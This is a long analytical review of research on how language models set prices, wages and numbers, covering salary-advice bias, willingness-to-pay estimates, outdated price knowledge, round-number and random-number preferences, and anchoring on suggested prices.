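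The researchers had deleted the freelancers' experience, which made age the best remaining clue to it, yet they conclude that age effects are deeply embedded in training. Rates rose by 35% between ages 22 and 37 and by only 8% between 37 and 60, roughly what one would expect if age was a proxy for years of work. That wouldn't explain why the instruction failed. Repeating the test on profiles that state experience would show how much of the premium is about age itself.

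Gender made no significant difference when the researchers added a man's or a woman's first name, even if they asked GPT-4o to adjust the rate for gender. A gap appeared only when they falsely claimed in the prompt that women charge much more for this work and told GPT-4o to price them higher. It then gave women 22% more, and with the reverse claim it gave men 20% more. Either the training text contains no strong link between these names and freelance rates, or the developers have trained the model not to act on one.

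### Why were the recommended rates so high?

The likely cause is training text that contains far more about American pay than about pay in Manila or Dhaka. The results with the location instruction suggest this, as does a comparison with actual US wages. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave 11 models the title, occupation, industry, location, year and number of positions for 2,004 American jobs. For jobs unrelated to AI, the models' salary estimates were on average only 3.5% above the prevailing wages in official records.

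Salaried jobs differ from freelance work and the two studies used different models, so the comparison is imperfect. But 3.5% is so far from 30% that a general tendency to inflate pay can hardly be the only cause.

Cues in the profile probably matter as well. In the same test, the estimates for AI jobs were 11% too high. Trabelsi and colleagues took 495 pairs of closely matched jobs and swapped the titles while keeping the other details fixed. An AI-related title raised the estimate by about 10%, but the official wages for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. Freelancers write their own profiles to sell themselves, and a model that reads "expert" and "perfectionist" can't inspect the work. If flattering words raise estimates as "AI" does, a model would give high rates across 60,000 such profiles even if its prior were well calibrated.

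The $23.60 may also be the wrong benchmark, because it is an average of asking rates and the study has no data on what clients paid. Beginners may post low rates to win their first reviews, which would make the models' rates look too high. If clients usually bargain the rate down, the models' rates exceed actual pay by more than the figures suggest. Text about freelance pay may also overstate typical rates, since people write plenty of advice telling freelancers to charge more, but this is a guess about training data that nobody outside the developers can check.

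Finally, the prompt asked for the "right" rate on behalf of contractors who want to offer their services. This sounds more like a request for selling advice than for a forecast, and models give sellers different numbers than they give buyers.

### Salary advice depends on who asks

Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT for salary advice without suggesting a figure. Two were versions of GPT-3.5, and the others were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The prompts described a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a programme manager in the San Francisco Bay Area, and asked what the opening offer in the salary negotiation should be. The graduate was asking in half the prompts and the hiring manager in the other half. The researchers also varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject.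 They sent each of the resulting 7,600 prompts to each version 13 times, for a total of 98,800 prompts per version.

The recommended salary varied most with the version of ChatGPT and with which side was asking. Changing the pronouns had a smaller but statistically significant effect in all four versions. Changing the university or subject also produced substantial gaps, but many of them did not hold from one version to the next. The answers for fictional and fraudulent universities were very inconsistent.

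A model can reasonably suggest a higher wage to a graduate than to an employer, because a human adviser would also tell the graduate to open high and the employer to open low. Its baseline answer therefore combines an estimate of what the job pays with a judgment about what the person asking should want, and an experiment that changes the role in the prompt changes both.

The gap between versions is harder to defend. At the time, ChatGPT moved people to another version when they used up their quota, so a graduate who asked the same question twice in one afternoon could get advice from two different models.

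In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) had job applicants describe themselves directly, for example as female, Hispanic or a refugee, and ask what opening salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver in one of five fields. They collected 30 answers for each combination from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold. The models often gave women substantially lower figures than men, and they tended to give "expatriates" higher figures than "refugees".

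These results seem to conflict with the absence of a gender gap among freelancers, but the two audits used different prompts and models. A first name in a profile is a weaker cue than a statement of one's sex, and asking what to request in an interview may lead a model to draw on text about how men and women negotiate. All the models in both audits are now obsolete, and the particular gaps may have shrunk or reversed since. Many of the gaps changed across the four ChatGPT versions, which came out within a year of each other.

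### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

The simplest way to get at a model's prior is to leave out the facts and ask what a graphic designer charges. This gives a typical figure, but it doesn't show how likely the model considers a rate of $25 or $150. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method from psychology that aims to recover the whole distribution. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they proceeded as follows:

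1. Pick a starting age, tell GPT-4 that a man is that old, and ask it to predict his total lifespan.
2. Record the prediction, for example 78.
3. Draw a random age between 1 and 78, for example 31.
4. Ask about a man of 31, and keep going.

They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each at temperature 1 and treated the last predictions as draws from the prior. In each round, the model sees data *d* and draws an answer *h* with probability proportional to p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*), and the program then draws new data from p(*d* | *h*). After enough rounds, the answers follow the prior, p(*h*), whatever the starting age.

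A small example makes this easier to see. Suppose a model's prior is that 25% of designers are "premium" and the rest "ordinary", and that 80% of premium designers and 40% of ordinary ones have a corporate client. If the prompt mentions a corporate client, the model should answer "premium" with probability

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%

and by the same rule it should answer "premium" 10% of the time if the prompt says there is no such client. Now start every chain with a premium designer. In the first round 80% of the prompts mention a corporate client, so the share of "premium" answers is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. After the second round it is 26%, and after the third it is 25%. Chains that start with an ordinary designer go to 22% and then up to 25%. Each round discards most of what is left of the starting point, and the prior is all that remains.

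Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to six everyday quantities, including cake baking times, pharaohs' reigns and film takings. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's answers in earlier experiments, though the researchers could only compare the two by eye. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate. Film takings were the only quantity in dollars, and their chains took 11 of the 12 rounds to settle, compared with three for cake baking times.

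GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method would work with any model and could be used to study pay. A researcher could tell the model that a designer's bill has reached $300 at a random moment during a job, ask for the final total, and then draw the figure for the next prompt from between zero and the model's answer.

The method assumes that the model responds to each figure as a Bayesian would, but the evidence for this is mixed, as the comparison on medical datasets in *AutoElicit* showed. If the model anchors on the $300, its estimate will be too close to that figure. The running bill is never larger than the final one, so the error always goes in the same direction and the chain would settle on a distribution that is too low. The measured prior would then include the effect of anchoring, which researchers want to separate from the prior.

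### What would a model pay for a better room?

When an agent shops for someone, its choices imply prices even if it never names one. If it regularly takes a room with a harbour view when the view costs $40 more, but doesn't when it costs $80 more, the implied price of the view is between $40 and $80.

Economists estimate such values with a logit model, which gives each option a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

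probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The score adds up the option's attributes, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the price has a negative coefficient. Willingness to pay for an attribute is then

willingness to pay = attribute coefficient / −(price coefficient)

If a harbour view adds 0.6 to the score and each extra dollar takes away 0.01, the view is worth 0.6 / 0.01 = $60. Dividing also removes the effect of how consistently a model chooses, since greater consistency makes all the coefficients larger.

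Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 pairs of hotel rooms, priced between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, and asked them to choose for a user about whom the prompt revealed nothing. The attributes came from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, so the researchers could compare the models' values with human ones. They measured each attribute in standard deviations before fitting the choices, so converting the coefficients to Hong Kong dollars also requires the standard deviations. GPT-4o's coefficients were 3.72 for access to the hotel club and −3.12 for price. The standard deviation is about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for an attribute that half the rooms have, so club access is worth (3.72 / 3.12) × (566 / 0.5), or about HK$1,350.

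| Attribute (values in HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and the club and free cancellation more. Gemini, the newest model, was closest to people on all six attributes except the view. Some of these values are unstable. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365.

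The prompt described the club in detail, including breakfasts and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues shortened this to mention only access to the club, its value fell by about half in all three models. A longer description of the view, with famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A hotel could easily exploit this without mentioning any numbers.

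Information about the user had even larger effects. When the user was a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's choices implied a value of HK$92,562 for the club, many times the price of the most expensive room. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so its choices showed no trade-off from which to estimate a value. The default values in the table may matter little once an agent has information about its user, although the agent can then give that information too much weight.

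The researchers also repeated the test with prices in US dollars, which made each number about an eighth as large. Converted back to Hong Kong dollars, willingness to pay stayed much the same, apart from a few values. If the models had responded to the size of the numbers, price differences would have looked trivial and willingness to pay would have risen about eightfold. At least in this task, the models treated a price as an amount of money and not just as a number.

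Three models are too few to say much about models in general. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) ran a similar test on 28, using 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels. Five small models picked the first hotel on the list almost regardless of what it was, so their choices can't be used to estimate what they value. For the 20 models with reliable estimates, at a rate of $250 a night, the implied value of one extra point in the guest review score (out of ten) ranged from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269. Kireyev estimates the human value at between $0 and about $61, based on how review scores relate to hotel prices and real bookings.

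Even the lowest model figure was above the human range. But the human figures come from other methods, and nobody has given these same choices to people. A real guest can look at photographs and may have learned to distrust review scores, while the models had a short card of facts on which the score stood out. The dollar values also depended on the format. When Kireyev asked for reasoning before the answer, the value of a review point fell in all five models tested this way, in one case from $1,020 to $147. Agents that reason at length may therefore pay less for a higher score than the headline figures suggest.

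The ranking of the models was much steadier than the dollar values, and the differences between models affected how much they spent. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed. The implied value of a review point was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for its Mini version and $500 for Nano. More capable models chose more consistently, but they did not systematically favor cheaper or better rooms.

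The results for hotels may not apply to other products. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Ngwe and Israeli derived willingness to pay from models' survey responses and judged it realistic and comparable to human estimates. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that, in one laptop study, their GPT-3.5 values for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human values, which is, if anything, too low.

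Researchers can also ask a model for the value directly. *LLM-SAA* (2026) tests a model that stands in for consumers at a Philippine university and states how much extra they would pay for chocolate with an award or a regional origin. One version of the prompt adds the answers of six respondents. Comparing the responses with and without those answers shows how far a little market data moves the model from its prior.

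### Do models remember old prices?

Prices keep changing after a model's training text ends, so an agent with no current data might recommend the prices of two or three years ago.

The best evidence on this question concerns inflation. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5 answer the Bank of England's household survey in the role of its real respondents. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before British inflation surged. When the prompt contained no price data, the model's estimates of current inflation for February 2023 averaged about 3%. Actual inflation was 9.2% that month, and had averaged 2.6% over the three decades before the model's cutoff. When the prompt gave recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and other goods, the model's average estimate rose to between 9.4% and 10.8%, depending on the sampling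 temperature. The real households' answers averaged 8.6%.

So the prior was badly out of date, and four figures in the prompt were enough to override it. The figures may have had too much influence, since the model given the same data predicted inflation of about 5.4% five years ahead, whereas the households expected about 3.9%.

When Anesti and colleagues asked newer ChatGPT models without price data, the average answer rose by about three percentage points for each year later a model was released, even among models with the same stated cutoff. The researchers suspect that later training on human feedback exposed the models to news of the surge. British inflation then fell quickly, so answers that reflected the surge were soon too high.

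An agent that sets prices needs to know the price level, though, and inflation is only the rate at which that level changes. Suppose a British designer's going rate was £50 in February 2022 and rose with consumer prices. A year later it would be £54.60, and an agent still using the old rate would be 8% too low. The error would grow with each further year of rising prices. Because an out-of-date price level would normally make recommendations too low, and the recommendations in the freelancer case were too high, there is reason to doubt that old prices explain much of that case.

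The developer's stated cutoff is a poor guide to how old a model's figures are. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated American inflation figures, interest rates, share prices and similar facts. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021. Asking the model doesn't help much either. GPT-5 correctly answered 76% of the questions that couldn't be answered by repeating an earlier value, yet its self-reported knowledge covered only 38% of the whole test.

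An outdated answer doesn't come with a warning. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) examines facts that had changed since the cutoffs of six older open models, such as who coaches a team or owns a company. Measures of the models' uncertainty were almost useless for spotting these facts. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activations did far better, so the activations contain some signal that a fact may have changed. It is unknown whether they contain one for prices. Unlike a team's head coach, who is replaced suddenly, a designer's rate rises gradually, by a few per cent a year, so an old figure never becomes plainly false.

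House prices could help show what price level a model assumes, because they vary so much by place and date. Models can appraise a house sensibly from its size and amenities, and they do considerably better when the prompt includes examples of similar properties nearby. We would expect this if models have learned what makes one house worth more than another but have only a vague idea of local price levels. However, the examples could also help in other ways, for instance by showing how much an extra bedroom adds in that area, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model's own price level is out of date.

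None of these studies compares a model's baseline prices or wages with official figures year by year to find which year fits best. The salary records that Trabelsi and colleagues used would allow a first attempt, since they cover fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and the prompts stated the year. If a model gives 2023 wages regardless of the year stated, its estimates should fall further below the official figures with each later year. The average error was 3.5% upward, which suggests that the problem is small for these jobs, but an average over three years could hide a decline relative to the official figures.

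## Why do so many answers fall on the same few numbers?

Language models use only a small part of the available range of numbers. When they divide a client's savings, nearly every percentage is a multiple of 5. Yet when someone asks for a random number from 1 to 100, models trained to follow requests almost never give a multiple of 10. Both habits probably reflect how people answer each kind of request. Training models to follow requests also makes their answers less varied, but nobody has shown that it causes them to round when they divide money.

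### Round percentages and round grades

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. For each client, the model chose products and assigned each a percentage of the portfolio. The prompt set no rule about rounding. Without web search, multiples of 5 made up 89% to 100% of these percentages, depending on the model, with GPT-4o at 100%.

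Since one whole percentage in five is a multiple of 5, Ross and Lo measure the excess with a bias index:

*b* = (share − 0.20) / 0.80

The index is 0 if multiples of 5 make up 20% of answers, as they would in an even spread, and 1 if every answer is a multiple of 5. In a second round, the prompt required the model to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before answering. This lowered the share of multiples of 5 to between 63% and 69% for GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions. At 69%, the index is (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.61, so most of the excess remained. GPT-4o's share fell only to 96%, an index of 0.95.

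It is unclear why searching reduced the rounding. Greater diversification doesn't seem to explain it. A portfolio with more holdings needs smaller percentages, which leaves less room for multiples of 5, but search diversified GPT-4o's portfolios the most and GPT-4o kept rounding. Perhaps the search results added many unrounded figures to the prompt, such as an interest rate of 4.37%, and the newer models imitated that style. The effect may also be rare in practice, because the model never used the search tool when it was optional and used it for only 0.7% of profiles when encouraged.

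Search made different clients' portfolios more alike for all three GPT-5.4 models, so a model can stop rounding and still give everyone much the same numbers.

Older models rounded too. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and the grades clustered at multiples of 5. Rounding isn't necessarily a mistake, since teachers also round grades. But 65 was the most common score in every experiment, across different datasets, which suggests that the scores reflected more than the quality of the work. The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two stocks, one of which lost money a given percentage of the time. The probability of choosing that stock should fall steadily as the percentage rises, but it peaked at multiples of 10. Round numbers in a prompt can therefore distort a choice even when the answer isn't a number.

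A repeated figure can also come from the experiment itself. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether users from 193 countries should accept sums from $1 to $25 for an hour's delay. The researchers recorded any value above $25 as $25. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-Large-3's value for an hour was $25 for every country, but the model may have advised against nearly every offer. With the other two wordings, its estimates ranged from about $9 to $18 across continents.

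### What happens when a model picks a number at random?

A request for a random number gives no reason to favor any answer, so any preference must come from the model or the wording. To find out when these preferences arise, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared two versions of 15 small open models: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned model, which was further trained to follow requests. Ansari asked the tuned models for "a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive", with *N* set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Base models don't reliably follow requests, so Ansari showed them two worked examples and let them continue the pattern.

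Ansari calculated the probability of every answer directly instead of collecting samples. For a model that writes one digit at a time,

P(17) = P(1) × P(7 after 1) × P(stop after 17)

If these three probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model answers 17 with probability 0.18. Without the last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include the probability of every other answer that starts with a 1.

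Tuning increased the distance from an even spread in all 15 models. This distance is the share of the probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely, and for the numbers 1 to 30 it can be at most 0.967. It rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. In Google's gemma-3-4b it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned version answers 17 practically every time.

The table shows medians for the range from 1 to 100. In the first three rows, a value of 1 means the numbers have the same probability as they would if all numbers were equally likely. The last row is the average probability of an odd number divided by that of an even number, leaving out 1, 100, multiples of 5 and the model's favourite number.

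| Numbers | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 (without 100) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd relative to even | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Base models already avoid the ends of the range and slightly favour odd numbers, and tuning strengthens both tendencies. Models avoid round numbers only after tuning. The preference for odd numbers is less reliable than the other two tendencies, because tuned models favoured even numbers in about a third of the results for the ranges up to 20 and 30.

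Tuning doesn't give all models the same favourite number. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, tuned models favoured 7 in 28 of 33 tests, but 7 was already the most common favourite among base models. From 1 to 100, the tuned models' most common favourite was 42, in only 13 of the 33 tests. A base model's favourite doesn't predict its tuned version's favourite either. From 1 to 30, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 most often, with a probability of 18%, but the tuned version gave 15 with a probability of 99% and almost never gave 17.

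Sampling settings explain little of this clustering. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens, with top-p at 0.95, typically increased the distance from an even spread by only 0.035.

None of Ansari's models has more than 8 billion parameters, but West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion. When asked for a number from 0 to 10, the base model chose 7 most often, by a small margin, and four different tuning recipes all strengthened this preference. The larger models' answers were further from an even spread than those of the 8-billion-parameter models, so size alone doesn't seem to make answers more even.

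### Why are the favourites round in one task and not in the other?

Someone who asks for a random number wants one that looks random, and 50 doesn't look random to most people. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a survey of 200,000 people in which the favourite numbers between 1 and 100 contained a 7, such as 37 and 73. Someone who asks how much to put into bonds wants an estimate, and people usually give estimates in round numbers. A model that has learned how people answer both requests would avoid 50 when asked for a random number but readily write 50% when asked for a bond allocation.

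The two results could instead reflect differences between models, since Ansari tested small open models and Ross and Lo tested OpenAI's. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, the most frequent random numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini included 47, 57, 42 and 73, while the larger GPT-4o gave Ross and Lo only multiples of 5.

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) tested the effect of context more directly. It asked five open models for random numbers on short scales, such as 0 to 5, sometimes putting the instructions for a grading task before the request. Adding these instructions considerably changed which numbers the models favoured, even though they were still asked to pick at random.

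Several of these models favoured the highest or lowest number, while Ansari's tuned models almost never gave either. Asato and colleagues' method may explain the difference. They compared the probabilities of each digit as the next token, without checking that the model would answer with a digit alone.

A better test would ask the same model twice for a number from 1 to 100, once as a random number and once as the percentage of a portfolio to put into bonds. Running the test on both the base and tuned versions would also show whether tuning affects the two tasks in opposite ways.

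### Where could the favourites come from?

The simplest explanation is that models write the numbers they have seen most often. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) gives the example of "10%", which is a more common completion than "11%". *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that the frequency of numbers strongly affects models' choices, as do the identity and order of words.

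Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, tested whether the frequency of digits in training text affects the digits that models write. Under Benford's law, which describes many kinds of real data, a number starts with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The digits in a 22-terabyte training corpus followed this law closely. The researchers then gave six open models mathematical problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and the models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small. This suggests that digit frequency in training text affects answers most when a model is unsure.

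A number's overall frequency in text can't explain the random numbers, though. The number 1 is surely among the most common in any large body of text, but when the range ended at 10 or higher, Ansari's base models typically produced it less than half as often as a number inside the range. They also produced multiples of 10 only about as often as a uniform draw would. The models' choices must depend instead on how often people write a number in answer to a particular kind of request.

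Human conventions would produce this pattern. Financial advisers talk about portfolios with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, many freelancers charge whole dollars, and shops often set prices such as $59.99. If models follow these conventions, the most common endings in their answers should change with the product, with more 0s and 5s in hourly rates and more 9s in shop prices. A general tendency towards round numbers would give the same endings for both. None of these studies tests this, though the experiment would be easy to run.

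How a model splits numbers into tokens probably matters less. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Shao and colleagues still found too many small digits in both the Qwen and Llama families. Tuning also usually leaves the token vocabulary almost unchanged, so tokenization can't easily explain why only the tuned models avoid round numbers.

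A model that has a token for every number up to 999 uses one token for either 25 or 27, so the rounder percentage isn't shorter in tokens. A price of $60 takes fewer tokens than $59.85, but whether this makes $60 more likely is untested. Tokenization could also affect prices that the model has to calculate, since *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that the direction in which long numbers were split into tokens affected GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's arithmetic.

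There is good evidence that tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers, even when the model is scoring something. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had base and tuned versions of four models score translations on a scale from 0 to 9. The base models' scores varied widely, but the tuned models' scores gathered around 8 for most language pairs, even though the pattern of human ratings differed between pairs. The scores were less concentrated for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, possibly because the tuning data contained little text in those languages. In most cases, the tuned models still agreed better with the human ratings than the base models did.

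Nobody has made the same comparison for prices or portfolio percentages. Base models may round these just as much, because people do. Nobody knows why tuning leads models to choose one number over another, either.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) had Qwen3-4B choose numbers from 1 to 40. Switching off one neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%, while switching off any of 100 random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the neuron influences the choice, but not what in the training gave it that role.

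### What does rounding do to prices?

Suppose a seller wants a 60% margin on a T-shirt that costs $12. The right price is 12 / 0.4 = $30. If the cost rises to $12.80, the right price is $32, but an agent that rounds to the nearest $5 still charges $30, and the margin falls to 57.3%. Once the cost reaches $13, the right price is $32.50 and the agent rounds up to $35. The price stays the same while the cost rises by about 8%, then jumps by 17%.

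This rounding can also mislead a researcher who changes the cost slightly, sees the same answer, and concludes that the agent ignores costs. Averaging over many runs helps if the estimate behind the answer varies from run to run. Suppose a model's estimate of a designer's hourly rate is equally likely to be anywhere from $43 to $48, and the model rounds it to the nearest $5. It then answers $45 in 90% of runs and $50 in 10%, for an average of $45.50. If new market data raise the whole range by $1, the shares become 70% and 30%, and the average rises by $1 to $46.50, but a business that asks only once still gets $45 or $50.

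An agent can be right to keep giving the same number. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compares the reserve prices (the lowest a seller will accept) that people and language model agents set in auctions. With more than four bidders, the agents' averages stayed between 20 and 26, while people's rose to nearly 40 with ten bidders. But in the standard auction model, where bidders' values are private and independent, the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. If that model fits this experiment, people were wrong to raise their reserve prices when there were more bidders.

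Rounding also makes separate agents more likely to choose the same figure. If two freelancers' agents each pick a whole-dollar rate from $31 to $50, with every rate equally likely, they match 5% of the time. If both agents use a model that outputs $35 in a quarter of runs, $40 in half and $45 in a quarter, they match 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 37.5% of the time. A client who sees several bids of $40 may take this for agreement about what the work is worth, although the bids all come from one model.

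A rival who knows the favourite number can exploit it, for example by bidding $39. West and Potts measured how much being predictable hurts a model at hide and seek, against an opponent that had the model's probabilities and searched the most likely spot. A player that hid at random would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model won 75.5%, and Meta's tuned version won 31%. When an agent needs a random choice, Ansari recommends drawing the number with an ordinary random number generator and passing it to the model.

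But matching prices needn't be high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes simulated markets in which every seller was a language model agent. Depending on the agents' set-up, some markets ended near the monopoly price, and others ended at the price where no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The lower price came from set-ups in which the agents saw their rivals' prices and a summary of past prices.

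## How far does a suggested number move a model's answer?

In a large pricing experiment, plausible suggestions moved two models' prices about half to two thirds of the way towards the suggested figure, and absurd suggestions had little effect. The experiment tested only small commercial models and one product, a T-shirt. The effect also depends heavily on how the suggestion is made. When a user made the same suggestion as an objection to the model's first answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually abandoned its own price. Numbers that the prompt describes as random seem to have little effect on the newest models, but the evidence for that comes from trivia questions.

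### A price mentioned in the request

Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. With no suggestion, Claude's prices for the T-shirt averaged $63.71 and GPT's averaged $56.97. The researchers then added a sentence to the request in which somebody suggests one of eight prices. One was the model's own median price, $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT. Four were roughly 20% and 55% above and below that median. The other three fit the product badly: $10 (below the $12 unit cost), $160 and $1,000. The suggestions came from seven sources, ranging from an intern to the consultancy McKinsey, and the researchers ran every combination 300 times.

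On average across the sources, Claude's price fell by $5.38 when the suggestion was $52 and rose by $6.41 when it was $78. The anchoring index is therefore (6.41 + 5.38) / (78 − 52) = 0.45. For GPT it is (11.42 + 4.51) / (70 − 47) = 0.69. The table also includes the wider pairs of suggestions.

| Suggestions to Claude | Gap between its answers | Index | Suggestions to GPT | Gap between its answers | Index |
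|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52 and $78 | $11.79 | 0.45 | $47 and $70 | $15.93 | 0.69 |
| $30 and $100 | $9.75 | 0.14 | $26 and $90 | $26.06 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | $6.11 | 0.04 | $10 and $160 | $18.00 | 0.12 |
| $10 and $1,000 | $1.39 | 0.001 | $10 and $1,000 | $10.81 | 0.01 |

The index shrinks, and so does the gap in dollars, steadily for Claude and after the second row for GPT. Both models evidently compare the suggestion with something else, most likely the unit cost and the competitors' prices in the brief. This comparison limits GPT's answers less than Claude's. A suggestion of $1,000 raised GPT's average price by $5.55, or about a tenth, and Claude's by 48 cents.

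People don't seem to discount absurd numbers this much, judging by the $7,000 textbook in Quattrone and his colleagues' experiment. But those people had no product brief to check the number against. Nobody has asked pricing managers what they would charge for this T-shirt after an intern suggests $1,000.

Suggesting $160 moved Claude's answer by $5.20, almost as much as the $5.40 for $100. A price of $160 seems easier to defend than $10, though Cohen and Hage-Youssef treat the two as equally indefensible. The brief lists luxury T-shirts at $100 to $180, so a strategist could argue for $160, whereas a $10 shirt loses $2 on every sale before shipping.

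Claude sometimes compromises and sometimes copies the suggestion. When the suggestion was $52, 23.2% of its answers were exactly $52, compared with 1.7% without a suggestion. Copying alone would have lowered the average by about $2.50, but the average fell by $5.38, so the other answers must have dropped too, to an average of about $60.

GPT rarely copies a suggested price that differs from its usual one, but its answer is usually close to the suggestion. Without a suggestion, its most common price was $58. When $70 was suggested, only 7% of its answers matched exactly, but 85% were within $2. When the suggestion came from McKinsey, the average answer was $68.04 with a standard deviation of 80 cents, so nearly every answer must have been about $68. GPT apparently adjusts the suggestion to a nearby price of a kind it tends to choose, so a researcher who counted only exact matches would miss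 most of the influence.

When the suggestion was $58, GPT's average price rose from $56.97 to $60.52. That is higher than the suggestion, so a pull towards $58 can't be the reason. The added sentence seems to push GPT's price up in some other way. Relative to $60.52, the $47 suggestion lowered the price by $8.06 and the $70 suggestion raised it by $7.87, which is almost symmetrical. The index is unaffected, since a push common to both answers cancels in the subtraction. But a researcher who tested only one suggestion against the baseline would conclude that GPT moved 88% of the way to $70, or 45% of the way to $47.

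Other pricing tasks give different figures. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports indices of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, with 20 runs for each anchor. The other three models gave the same price in every run, regardless of the anchor. The anchor may have had no effect on them, or a small shift may have disappeared when they rounded.

### Does it matter who suggests the price?

The sources in the T-shirt experiment differed only in a few words, such as "an intern on the team" or "a previous analysis". The figures below are the index for each source, calculated from the suggestions 20% above and below the median. Each has a standard error of about 0.02.

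| Source of the suggestion | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| An intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| An external consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The user's manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that Claude weighs suggestions by the credibility of the source, and that GPT does so mainly when the suggestion matches its own price. They point out that a $70 suggestion raised GPT's price by about $11 whoever made it. GPT's average prices don't support the conclusion about GPT. With a suggestion of $58, its average price was $63.04 when the suggestion came from an intern and $58.39 when it came from McKinsey. With a suggestion of $70, both averages were about $68. Raising the suggestion by $12 therefore added about $5 when it came from the intern and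 nearly $10 when it came from McKinsey. GPT does give McKinsey more weight, but an unexplained upward push on its prices, strongest when the intern makes the suggestion, hides the difference at $70. At $47, where the push works against the suggestion, the intern lowered GPT's price by only 66 cents, while McKinsey lowered it by $7.60.

Giving McKinsey more weight than an intern is reasonable, and the weights Claude gave them would be right under plausible assumptions about their errors. By the rule for averaging two independent estimates, Claude's index of 0.30 for the intern would be right if the intern's errors were about 1.5 times as large as Claude's own, and its index of 0.63 for McKinsey would be right if McKinsey's errors were about three quarters as large as Claude's.

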